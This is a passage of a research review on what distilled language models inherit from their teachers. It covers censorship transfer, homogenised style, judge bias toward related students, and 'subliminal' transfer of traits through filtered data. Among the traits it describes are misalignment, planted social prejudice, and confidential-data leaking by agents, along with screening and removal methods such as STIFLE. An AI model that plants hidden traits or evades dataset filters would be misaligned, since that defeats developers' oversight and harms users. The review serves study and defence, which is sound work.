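In July 2026 the American company CTGT tested whether a student inherits political censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) describe using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked both models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine, to show whether a model avoids difficult subjects in general or specifically those sensitive in China.

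Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The gap is the score on the Chinese subject minus the score on its match. These are the results for the 76 pairs on core political subjects:

| Model | Chinese subjects | Matched subjects | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
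| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

(In some rows, the gap differs slightly from the difference between the first two columns because some pairs lacked a valid score.) The student taught by DeepSeek did not differ significantly from the untouched model.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which worry about inherited censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese ones, but a finding that distillation is safe could still help its business. The company has published its questions, scoring rules, code and models, so others can check the work. Semafor also noted that the test covers only one teacher and one student and does not establish why the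 censorship did not transfer.

The narrow training domain probably explains much of why the student did no worse than its base model on the full set of test pairs. Tiananmen Square does not come up when the teacher is calculating the value of an option, so the teacher's censorship hardly appears in the training text. Half of the test pairs did concern politically significant economic events, such as frozen deposits at banks in Henan, but those questions are still quite different from exercises in quantitative finance.

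Evidence from an earlier DeepSeek model supports this explanation. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but other models would answer. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. The six smaller student models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 samples from R1 censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same prompts.

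The researchers then deliberately added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the mix, and tested it on 200 new questions on the subject. With ten censored answers, about 1% of the data, the student censored 82% of its replies. With thirty, it censored 95.5%. When the ten answers were rewritten as one fixed refusal, it censored 98.5%. Scores in mathematics and science were largely unaffected, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the change. Some censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects.

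These results suggest that a student can easily learn censorship if the dataset contains examples of it. CTGT's test therefore supports using a censored teacher for calculations, but not for general questions and answers. A financial dataset may not be safe if it includes questions on topics such as the risks of Chinese property companies.

A student can also fail to learn its teacher's refusal of harmful requests. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on answers to ordinary questions, and this weakened the models' own safeguards even when safety-trained models had written the answers. Those teachers had little reason to refuse ordinary questions, so the students saw few examples of refusal.

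### Stock phrasing and loss of variety

Every answer carries the teacher's style, so style has more chances to transfer than a view about Taiwan. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced its accuracy, so much of what identifies a model is its choice of words. They also found that students can inherit many of these habits through synthetic data.

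A student model can inherit enough of its teacher's style to identify the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of the same base model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. A classifier could then identify which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

If many developers use similar teachers, their students may come to resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of such similarity between models. It gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means that two texts have the same embedding. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o sometimes used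 the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The paper mentions shared synthetic data as a possible cause but does not test it.

Jiang and colleagues' figures probably overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the baseline was answers to unrelated prompts. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

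Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, did compare models with people, though on different tasks. The tasks were writing mathematics problems and giving feedback on essays. On these two tasks, the models' texts were 78% more similar to one another in wording than the human texts were, and 51% more similar in meaning. Further training mostly increased surface variety and did not add new kinds of exercise or advice.

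The sameness in a student's output may originate in its base model rather than in synthetic data. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West fine-tuned a Llama-3.1 8B base model on about a thousand examples, including metaphors written by Claude. When they taught the model only the format of a metaphor, without any examples on the five subjects they tested, it still favoured one image for four of them. They then added one metaphor for each subject. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers, compared with 1% to 12% when it used the model's sixth most common image. The model did not learn comparisons with food, which it had never made before. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

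Five to seven copies of the same food metaphor were enough for the student to learn it. A teacher with little variety produces this kind of repetition across many prompts. So a dataset can strengthen a student's existing preferences with very few examples, and can introduce a new preference if the teacher repeats it.

Schaffelder and Gatt measured the teacher's effect directly. They took about 15,000 questions with human answers, had models answer the same questions, and fine-tuned Llama on each set of answers. They then used the original Llama to calculate the perplexity of each student's answers, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. The lowest possible value is 1, and a low value here means that the student's answers are close to what Llama would have written without fine-tuning.

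| Source of the training answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Four models from different developers | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Small models taught the 8B student, and the largest ones, including the closed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, taught the 70B student. Training on one Llama model's answers narrowed the students' output slightly and training on answers from four models broadened it, but human answers had a much larger effect. Higher perplexity is not always better, since nonsense also raises it. The single teacher was always a Llama and the group of four included other families, so the comparison changes both the number of teachers and the mix of families. It also doesn't show how GPT-4o would do as the only teacher.

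A student trained on synthetic text is not necessarily worse overall. For *KORMo* (2025), a project to build a Korean and English model, researchers trained two small models in English, one only on web text and the other only on synthetic text. The model trained on synthetic text scored slightly higher on average, 45.66 against 44.48. But the tests covered knowledge, reading and common sense, and a model could do well on them even if it wrote the same story every time it was asked for one.

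### When the judge is related to the teacher

Inherited habits can also distort evaluations of a student. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two students gave the better answer. If the judge is related to one student's teacher, it may rate that student higher for its familiar style. Li, Sun and colleagues call this preference leakage.

Their definition involves a generator *G*, which made the training data, and a judge *J*, which gives a score *S* to the student's answer *y*. Leakage occurs when a related judge gives a higher expected score than an unrelated judge *J′* that is equally good at assessing quality:

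E[*S*_J(*y*) | *J* related to *G*] > E[*S*_J′(*y*) | *J′* unrelated to *G*]

The generator and judge can be related in three ways. They may be the same model, one may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers. All three teachers then judged the students in pairs on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

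To measure leakage between students A and B, the researchers compared each student's win rate under its own teacher (*w*) with its average win rate under both teachers (*m*):

leakage score = ½ × [(*w*_A − *m*_A) / *m*_A + (*w*_B − *m*_B) / *m*_B]

A score of zero means that, on balance, neither teacher favours its own student. The results, averaged over the two benchmarks, were:

| Teachers compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
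|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may simply have similar tastes, in which case the score could not detect a bias they share.

A bias of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose that people compare two students on 100 questions and prefer B's answer on 55 of them. Each student's teacher then judges the same answers and wrongly awards its own student ten extra wins:

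| Judge | Wins for A | Wins for B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 55 | B |
| A's teacher | 55 | 45 | A |
| B's teacher | 35 | 65 | B |

Student A averages 45 wins under the two teachers and B averages 55, so the leakage score is ½ × (10/45 + 10/55), or about 20%. The experiment's score for GPT-4o and Gemini was higher. A developer who used A's teacher as the only judge would choose the worse student.

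Leakage was nearly as strong when one model descended from the other, at 19.3% to 22.3% for the Mistral students. It fell to 8.9% for closely related models in the same family and 2.8% for more distant ones. It also grew with the share of synthetic data, with no safe threshold. Leakage depended heavily on the training method, and was 5.2% when the teacher only ranked pairs of answers instead of writing them. It was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming questions.

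The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so asking a judge to identify the author would not reveal the problem. The same risk may arise during training, for instance in *RubricEM*, where Gemini models supplied both the first examples and the scores.

### Testing the remedies

Filtering is most useful for biases that are easy to find by subject, such as political censorship, but it has to be thorough. If a dataset of about 1,000 examples contains 100 censored answers about Taiwan, a filter that removes 90% of them leaves ten. Training on ten censored examples led Naseh and colleagues' student model to censor 82% of its replies. Stereotypes are harder to filter because each biography may be unobjectionable on its own.

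Li, Chen and colleagues tried three other treatments. Replacing words such as "Arabic" with a blank helped mainly when only 5% of the data was synthetic. Adding a warning that the text may contain bias worked better for gender than for culture. Changing the training objective, so that synthetic and real examples had similar internal representations, helped most with broad classification tasks. No treatment worked well on every task.

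Mixing teachers broadens the student's output somewhat and dilutes the style of any one teacher. The gain may be limited if the teachers resemble one another as much as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Mixing can also make the student less safe. When Schaffelder and Gatt trained the 70B Llama on the output of several teachers, it gave more dangerous answers to harmful requests as the teachers got larger.

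Human data had the largest effect in their experiments. It also nearly removed the 8B model's preference for its own summaries over those of other models. That preference was 0.258 in the original model, 0.193 after training on one teacher, 0.159 after four and −0.013 after human answers. But human data also weakened the model's safeguards and lowered the quality of its answers. Adding some human data does not guarantee protection either. In Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment, bias grew from round to round even though half of each mixture was real data.

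The simplest precaution against preference leakage is to choose a judge from a different family than the teacher, and preferably to use several. Outsiders cannot be sure that two closed models are unrelated, because providers may not name the models that generated their training data. Li, Sun and colleagues found that telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples worked best, reducing their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

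An audit should test the student against its own base model as well as its teacher. CTGT's figures make it possible to estimate how much of the teacher's censorship gap reached the student:

(student's gap − base model's gap) / (teacher's gap − base model's gap) = (−1.39 − 0.43) / (45.45 − 0.43) ≈ −4%

The result is close to zero, which means no measurable transfer. The base model matters because it may already have the bias. Across all 152 pairs, CTGT's three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, including the untouched model, had gaps between +2.58 and +3.94. Without the untouched model for comparison, an auditor might have mistaken a gap of about three points for a trace of DeepSeek's influence. The comparison is easy to run when the base model is open-weight, but it can find only the biases that somebody thought to test for.

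## Can a student inherit a trait that the training text does not show?

A student can copy a censored answer or a stock phrase that appears in the training text, but it can also acquire a trait that the text does not visibly show, which is called subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait, had it write about something unrelated, and removed anything that might refer to the trait. They then trained another copy of the same model on what remained, and that copy acquired the trait.

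### Owls and number sequences

Their simplest experiment had five steps:

1. They added a system prompt to GPT-4.1 nano, a closed OpenAI model, telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This was the teacher.
2. They gave the teacher short number sequences to continue and collected 30,000 answers.
3. A program discarded every answer that was not a properly formatted list of numbers. This removed 23% to 38% of the answers, depending on the teacher. They kept a random 10,000 of the rest.
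4. They fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano, without the system prompt, on these examples for ten passes.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

GPT-4.1 nano chose the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Preferences for four other animals and five trees also rose, to varying degrees. Some control students trained on numbers from a teacher without a system prompt, and others on numbers from teachers that preferred a different animal or tree. Neither group showed a comparable rise, so the cause had to be something specific to the numbers from the teacher that preferred owls.

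Those numbers probably don't refer to owls. The answers could contain only 16 different characters, all digits, spaces or punctuation. When Cloud and colleagues put the examples in a prompt instead of training on them, GPT-4.1 nano showed no new preference. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect.

The researchers then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, so that it endorses violence or crime in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers made a teacher from GPT-4.1 this way and had it continue number sequences. They also removed any answer containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 10% of the time, while the original GPT-4.1 never did. Students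 of the control teachers, which had trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, gave such answers less than 1% of the time.

Reasoning traces had nearly the same effect. The misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and any trace that a judge model flagged as suspicious, 56% of the total. The student still gave misaligned answers, some of which recommended murder, about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Both misalignment tests added formatting instructions that made the questions look more like the training data. This increased the measured rates, so the rates in ordinary conversation may be lower.

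Most unrelated models did not pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues tried every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, and also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reliably passed preferences to each other. According to an interview with an OpenAI developer, those two started from the same weights, while mini and nano did not. The failed transfers suggest that the numbers did not contain a hidden reference to owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn from one.

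### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, and its core takes only a few lines. Let θ be the weights from which teacher and student both start, and f(θ) the model's outputs on some set of prompts. The teacher acquires its trait when its weights move a small distance ε in a direction Δ. The Jacobian, J, records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. To a close approximation, the teacher's outputs become:

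f(θ + εΔ) ≈ f(θ) + εJΔ

The student starts at θ and learns to match these outputs. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start that difference is εJΔ, and the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is −εJᵀJΔ. One training step goes down the slope, so with a learning rate η the student's weights move by:

ηεJᵀJΔ

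The inner product of this movement with Δ is positive if the student moves partly in the teacher's direction and negative if it moves away:

Δ · ηεJᵀJΔ = ηε(JΔ) · (JΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The product is zero only if JΔ is zero, meaning the teacher's new trait did not change its outputs on those prompts. The full theorem also covers the loss normally used to train language models. Under the theorem, if the teacher took one small step to reduce some loss, the student's step will also reduce that loss unless the product is zero.

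Imitation can transfer a trait and also produce side effects that the teacher does not have. Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on number prompts rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so that J = (1, 2). Only the teacher's first weight changes, so Δ = (1, 0). If ε and η are both 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.01, 0.02). Its first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's, but its second weight moves twice as far, even though the teacher's second weight did not change.

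The theorem covers one small step towards the teacher's complete output probabilities, whereas the students in the experiments took many steps on a filtered sample of text. The owl-loving teacher also had the same weights as its student and differed only in its system prompt, so there was no Δ, although Cloud and colleagues got similar results with fine-tuned teachers. The theorem gives the direction of the movement but does not show whether the effect is large enough to notice. If teacher and student start from different weights, the student's first step mostly reduces the difference between the two original models, and the guarantee no longer holds.

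An experiment with a small image classifier came closer to the theorem's conditions. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and also had 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise, and could then recognise digits with high accuracy. This worked when the two networks had the same starting weights. It also worked, though less well, when the student had different starting weights but was first trained to imitate the untrained teacher. With only three extra outputs, a student trained this second way reached about 37% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

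### What carries the trait

The first explanations concerned individual tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" unavoidably raises the probability of an unrelated number such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues then found that traits still transferred without the entangled tokens in training. They traced the transfer to divergence tokens, the few places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. The transfer disappeared when they excluded those places from training.

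Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, object that this locates the signal without explaining how it changes the student. Their explanation uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change a model's behaviour. The researchers measured the average change that a system prompt about loving cats made to the teacher's activations, and the average change that training made to the student's. The two changes pointed in similar directions. When they removed the prompt's average change from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers, almost nothing transferred. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, it lost more than half of its new preference.

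This explanation also helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B and found four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) whose steering vectors could not make the model prefer them. Preferences for these four did not transfer through number sequences either. The explanation would also account for why traits do not pass between unrelated models, because the direction that represents cats in one model represents something else, or nothing, in another.

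Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked why a model's love of cats should affect the numbers it writes. The link could be meaningful, such as more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or it could be an accident left in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but it made transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. This is good evidence for accidental links, though they ran only one version of the test.

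Hadley and Gultepe's other main result conflicts with that of Blank and colleagues. They found a steering vector in students whose teachers had been given one directly, but not in students whose teachers had a system prompt. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Blank and colleagues derived their vector from the effect of the system prompt itself, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used the model's response to requests such as "Tell me about cats". But the difference in measurement cannot explain why the preference did not reliably transfer when Hadley and Gultepe trained a steering vector on the prompted teachers' numbers. The two groups mostly used different models, and nobody has settled the question.

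Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the explanations across whole families of traits. They gave a teacher one of 30 traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how the student's probabilities changed for all 30. Steering the untrained model with the teacher's vector predicted the pattern of changes fairly well, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81 in twelve settings. The correlations for two measures based on entangled tokens never exceeded 0.44 and were often close to zero.

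They also found that in 678 of 900 tests, some other trait grew more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of choosing green more than its probability of choosing emerald. An auditor who tests a student only for the teacher's known preference could therefore miss a larger change in a related one.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

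Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a popular shortcut. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix of weights, known as an adapter:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the frozen matrix, B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and α controls the size of the change. The rank, r, limits how complicated the change can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

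In Qwen2.5-7B, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. These are the results for a teacher that preferred wolves, where the untrained model chose the wolf 8.9% of the time:

| Adapter rank | Student chooses the wolf |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and its maker, was present during training. The rank-32 student chose the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty system prompt, not far above the untrained model. Nief and colleagues removed most of the effect by switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen". The student had apparently learned to express the preference when the prompt contained words that had accompanied the numbers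 in training. A student trained and tested with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT chose the wolf up to 97.9% of the time.

This is a serious challenge, and Blank and colleagues confirm its main point, finding no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. But calling the effect an artifact of LoRA goes beyond the evidence, because Cloud and colleagues trained all the weights of their image classifier and it still acquired the teacher's ability. Many groups use LoRA, especially those with few processors, so an effect limited to it would still matter.

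Researchers also disagree about other conditions for transfer. Nief and colleagues observed it with plain gradient descent, the simplest way of updating weights, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this and concluded that transfer requires a method that scales each weight's updates separately. Nief and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments the same model chose the target animal almost every time. The outcome evidently depends on training settings that nobody has fully identified.

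Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results by fine-tuning GPT models through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a model. The service may use LoRA, which would fit the argument of Nief and colleagues, but neither group can check. The best-known experiments on the hidden effects of synthetic data therefore depend on a closed procedure, and outsiders will be unable to repeat them once OpenAI closes the service.

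### Faithful paraphrases

Few groups train models on lists of numbers. Training on rewritten documents is much more common, and rewriting should leave a teacher little room to add anything of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used versions of GPT-4.1 nano with a strong preference for a particular animal to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A judge model scored each paraphrase for accuracy from 0 to 1, and they kept only those above 0.95. They then fine-tuned ordinary copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases.

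The student trained on paraphrases from the teacher with a preference for dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under three points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

They then gave the dolphin-loving teacher sentences that insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. Training a student on the teacher's paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. The teacher had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, which is probably too few to explain the result. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins was not the cause.

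A developer could therefore check that every rewritten document keeps its original meaning and still pass on a teacher's preference. But Gisler and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, tested only preferences about animals, and again relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### Bias that crosses model families

Other researchers have found that more harmful traits can pass between unrelated models. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone could deliberately plant a social prejudice through harmless-looking text. A teacher model with weakened safeguards and a bias about one social group wrote stories and code. The researchers removed every example that mentioned the group or hinted at it, then fine-tuned ordinary models on the rest. They tested these models with questions that gave too little information to answer,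 so the correct reply was "unknown". The bias score rises when a model picks the stereotyped group instead.

The scores rose substantially while results on general benchmarks hardly changed. The increase was much larger when teacher and student came from the same model family. These are averages over four stereotypes:

| Student | Change in bias score, teacher from the same family | Change in bias score, Llama teacher |
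|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +19.27 | +6.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +13.54 | −2.69 |

A teacher with its safeguards intact did not have this effect, and its data slightly reduced the bias of a Llama student.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a larger effect between different model families. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools, some including harmful steps such as interfering with another program. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these records and tested whether it would leak confidential information in a simulated company.

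| Training records | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Gemini's, with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini's, harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, harmless from the start | 11.0% |
| A public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. More than half of the increase also appeared with records that were harmless from the start, so much of it was not caused by a hidden malicious trait. Fine-tuning on any records of this kind may make a model less restrained. The result is also based on a single test prompt.

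These results resemble subliminal learning but are probably mostly a different effect. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, traits passed through numbers, which can carry almost no meaning, and through solutions to mathematics problems. Cho and colleagues got their largest effects from stories, smaller ones from code and negligible ones from mathematics. This pattern would be expected if the signal lay in choices of character, plot and wording that were each too faint for a filter to catch but all pushed in the same direction. A different model could learn from such choices because they have the same meaning for it.

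The evidence from tool records also does not rule out a visible signal. Dixit does not know whether the trait lies in the wording of the records or in the order of the steps, and suggests replacing the tool names with random synonyms to find out. Dixit also cites work by Draganov and colleagues, in which attitudes passed between model families and survived paraphrasing of the whole dataset. Gisler and colleagues point out that, in an earlier account of that work, the text still contained associations with the trait after filtering.

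A faint visible signal does not easily explain why Mistral gained about three times as much bias from a teacher in its own family as from one in another family. The most plausible explanation is that the stories carried both a visible signal and accidental traces of the teacher's weights, and that mostly the visible signal crossed between families. Researchers could test this by having an unrelated, neutral model rewrite the stories. The rewriting should preserve any bias carried by plot and character but remove most of the accidental traces.

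### A closed teacher and an open student

Usually, a closed model from one company writes training data for an open student from another. The two have different base models, so the student is unlikely to acquire a trait in the way that Cloud and colleagues describe. They tested one such pair, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, and preferences for six animals did not reliably pass in either direction. For a group training such a student, the teacher's visible biases are the greater concern, along with slight leanings like those in the stories.

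Outsiders often cannot confirm that two models have different origins. Researchers know that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share a starting point only because a developer mentioned it in an interview. Somebody who trains OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Google's Gemma on text from the same company's closed model can't check whether the two share starting weights. A rule requiring developers to name the teacher model would not settle this unless providers also disclosed the teacher's base model.

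Separate origins may not prevent inheritance either. In the image experiment, a student with different starting weights became receptive to the teacher's traits after it learned to imitate the teacher's original version. An open-weight model already trained on a lot of text from GPT models might likewise become more receptive to a later GPT teacher, but this is speculation because none of these studies tested it with language models.

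Replacing a closed teacher with an open-weight one can increase the risk that a student inherits a trait the training text does not show. The risk is greatest when a model trains on its own output or that of a closely related model, which is easy to do when the weights are free to download. But a group with the weights can at least find out where both models came from and examine what training changed.

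### Detecting and removing hidden traits

Reading the training examples does not reveal the trait, and asking another model to read them has not worked either. Testing the student's behaviour can reveal it, but the tests should include prompts in the format of the training data, because effects were stronger with such prompts in all the experiments with numbers and reasoning traces. A student could pass an ordinary evaluation and show the trait only under the system prompt used in its training.

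Cho and colleagues tried screening the dataset before training. They wrote out a suspected prejudice as a sentence, put it in a model's prompt, and measured how much more probable the dataset's answers became. They did the same with 20 harmless sentences of the same form and calculated:

z = (average shift for the suspected bias − average shift for the harmless sentences) / standard deviation of the harmless shifts

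The test flagged a dataset when its z-score was above 3. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but with so few neutral datasets, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 22%. It flagged all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias. The test can find only biases that someone has thought to write down. It also gave false alarms when the scoring model came from a different family than the teacher. Groups with a closed teacher usually cannot avoid these false alarms by scoring with the teacher itself, because closed services rarely provide the necessary probabilities.

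Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait in the training signal by calculating how each dataset would push the model's activations. In Gemma, the push from a dataset resembled the steering vector they had applied to its teacher. The resemblance was weaker in Llama, and they found nothing useful when the teacher had a system prompt, which is the more realistic case. They knew the right vectors in advance and doubt that they could have identified the traits otherwise.

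Most methods of removing a trait require knowing what the trait is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, point this out for several methods, including masking divergence tokens and removing the steering vector. Their own method, STIFLE, doesn't require knowing the trait, but it assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes to about the same degree, while the skills a student learns vary from task to task.

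The teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on each. Every copy ends up with a different change in its weights. STIFLE takes the average change, Δ̄, and a matrix S that records how the changes vary between datasets, and calculates a direction:

u = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

When trait and skill vary independently, this amounts to dividing each component's average by its variance. An invented example with three datasets shows why that helps:

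| Component | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.83 |

The skill is five times as large as the trait in the plain average, but after the division the trait is 60 times as large as the skill, so the calculated direction is almost entirely the trait.

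Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. At the right strength, this eliminated the preference for the animal and barely reduced performance on the task. Pushing the weights much further along the same line made the model mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. A researcher who did not know the trait could discover it this way.

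STIFLE needs only text from the teacher, so a group that can edit the student's weights could use it with a closed teacher. The group would have to pay for several datasets and several rounds of fine-tuning. The method always returns some direction, but that direction might represent a harmless habit that runs through everything the teacher writes, such as short answers, so somebody has to interpret it. Egan and colleagues tested it only with rank-8 adapters and with a teacher and student that shared a base model. They have not tried it on a trait that appears only in certain circumstances, such as a backdoor that a particular phrase activates, where their assumption that a trait affects every dataset about equally might fail.

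## How is a capability distilled when only the teacher's text is available?

Closed services usually return only text, without the token probabilities that white-box distillation uses. The simplest black-box method fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers. Newer methods also use the student's own attempts, and some of these methods need the teacher only before training starts.

### What a closed service withholds

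Take the earlier example of a teacher that gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.3, leaving 0.1 for everything else. Suppose the student gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and is zero only if they are the same. It has two directions, forward and reverse. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's:

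forward KL = Σ q × ln(q/p) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.157

reverse KL = Σ p × ln(p/q) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.120

(The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.)

Forward KL becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher often uses, so minimising it makes the student cover everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher rarely uses, so the student can drop some of the teacher's alternatives and concentrate on those it can reproduce. This often suits a small model.

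Both calculations need all of the teacher's probabilities. If the service returns only the word "large", training has to assign that word a probability of 1 and every other token a probability of 0. The loss is then the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This table shows how strongly one training example pushes the student's score for each token up or down, calculated as the target probability minus the student's probability.

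| What the student trains on | "large" | "big" | Everything else |
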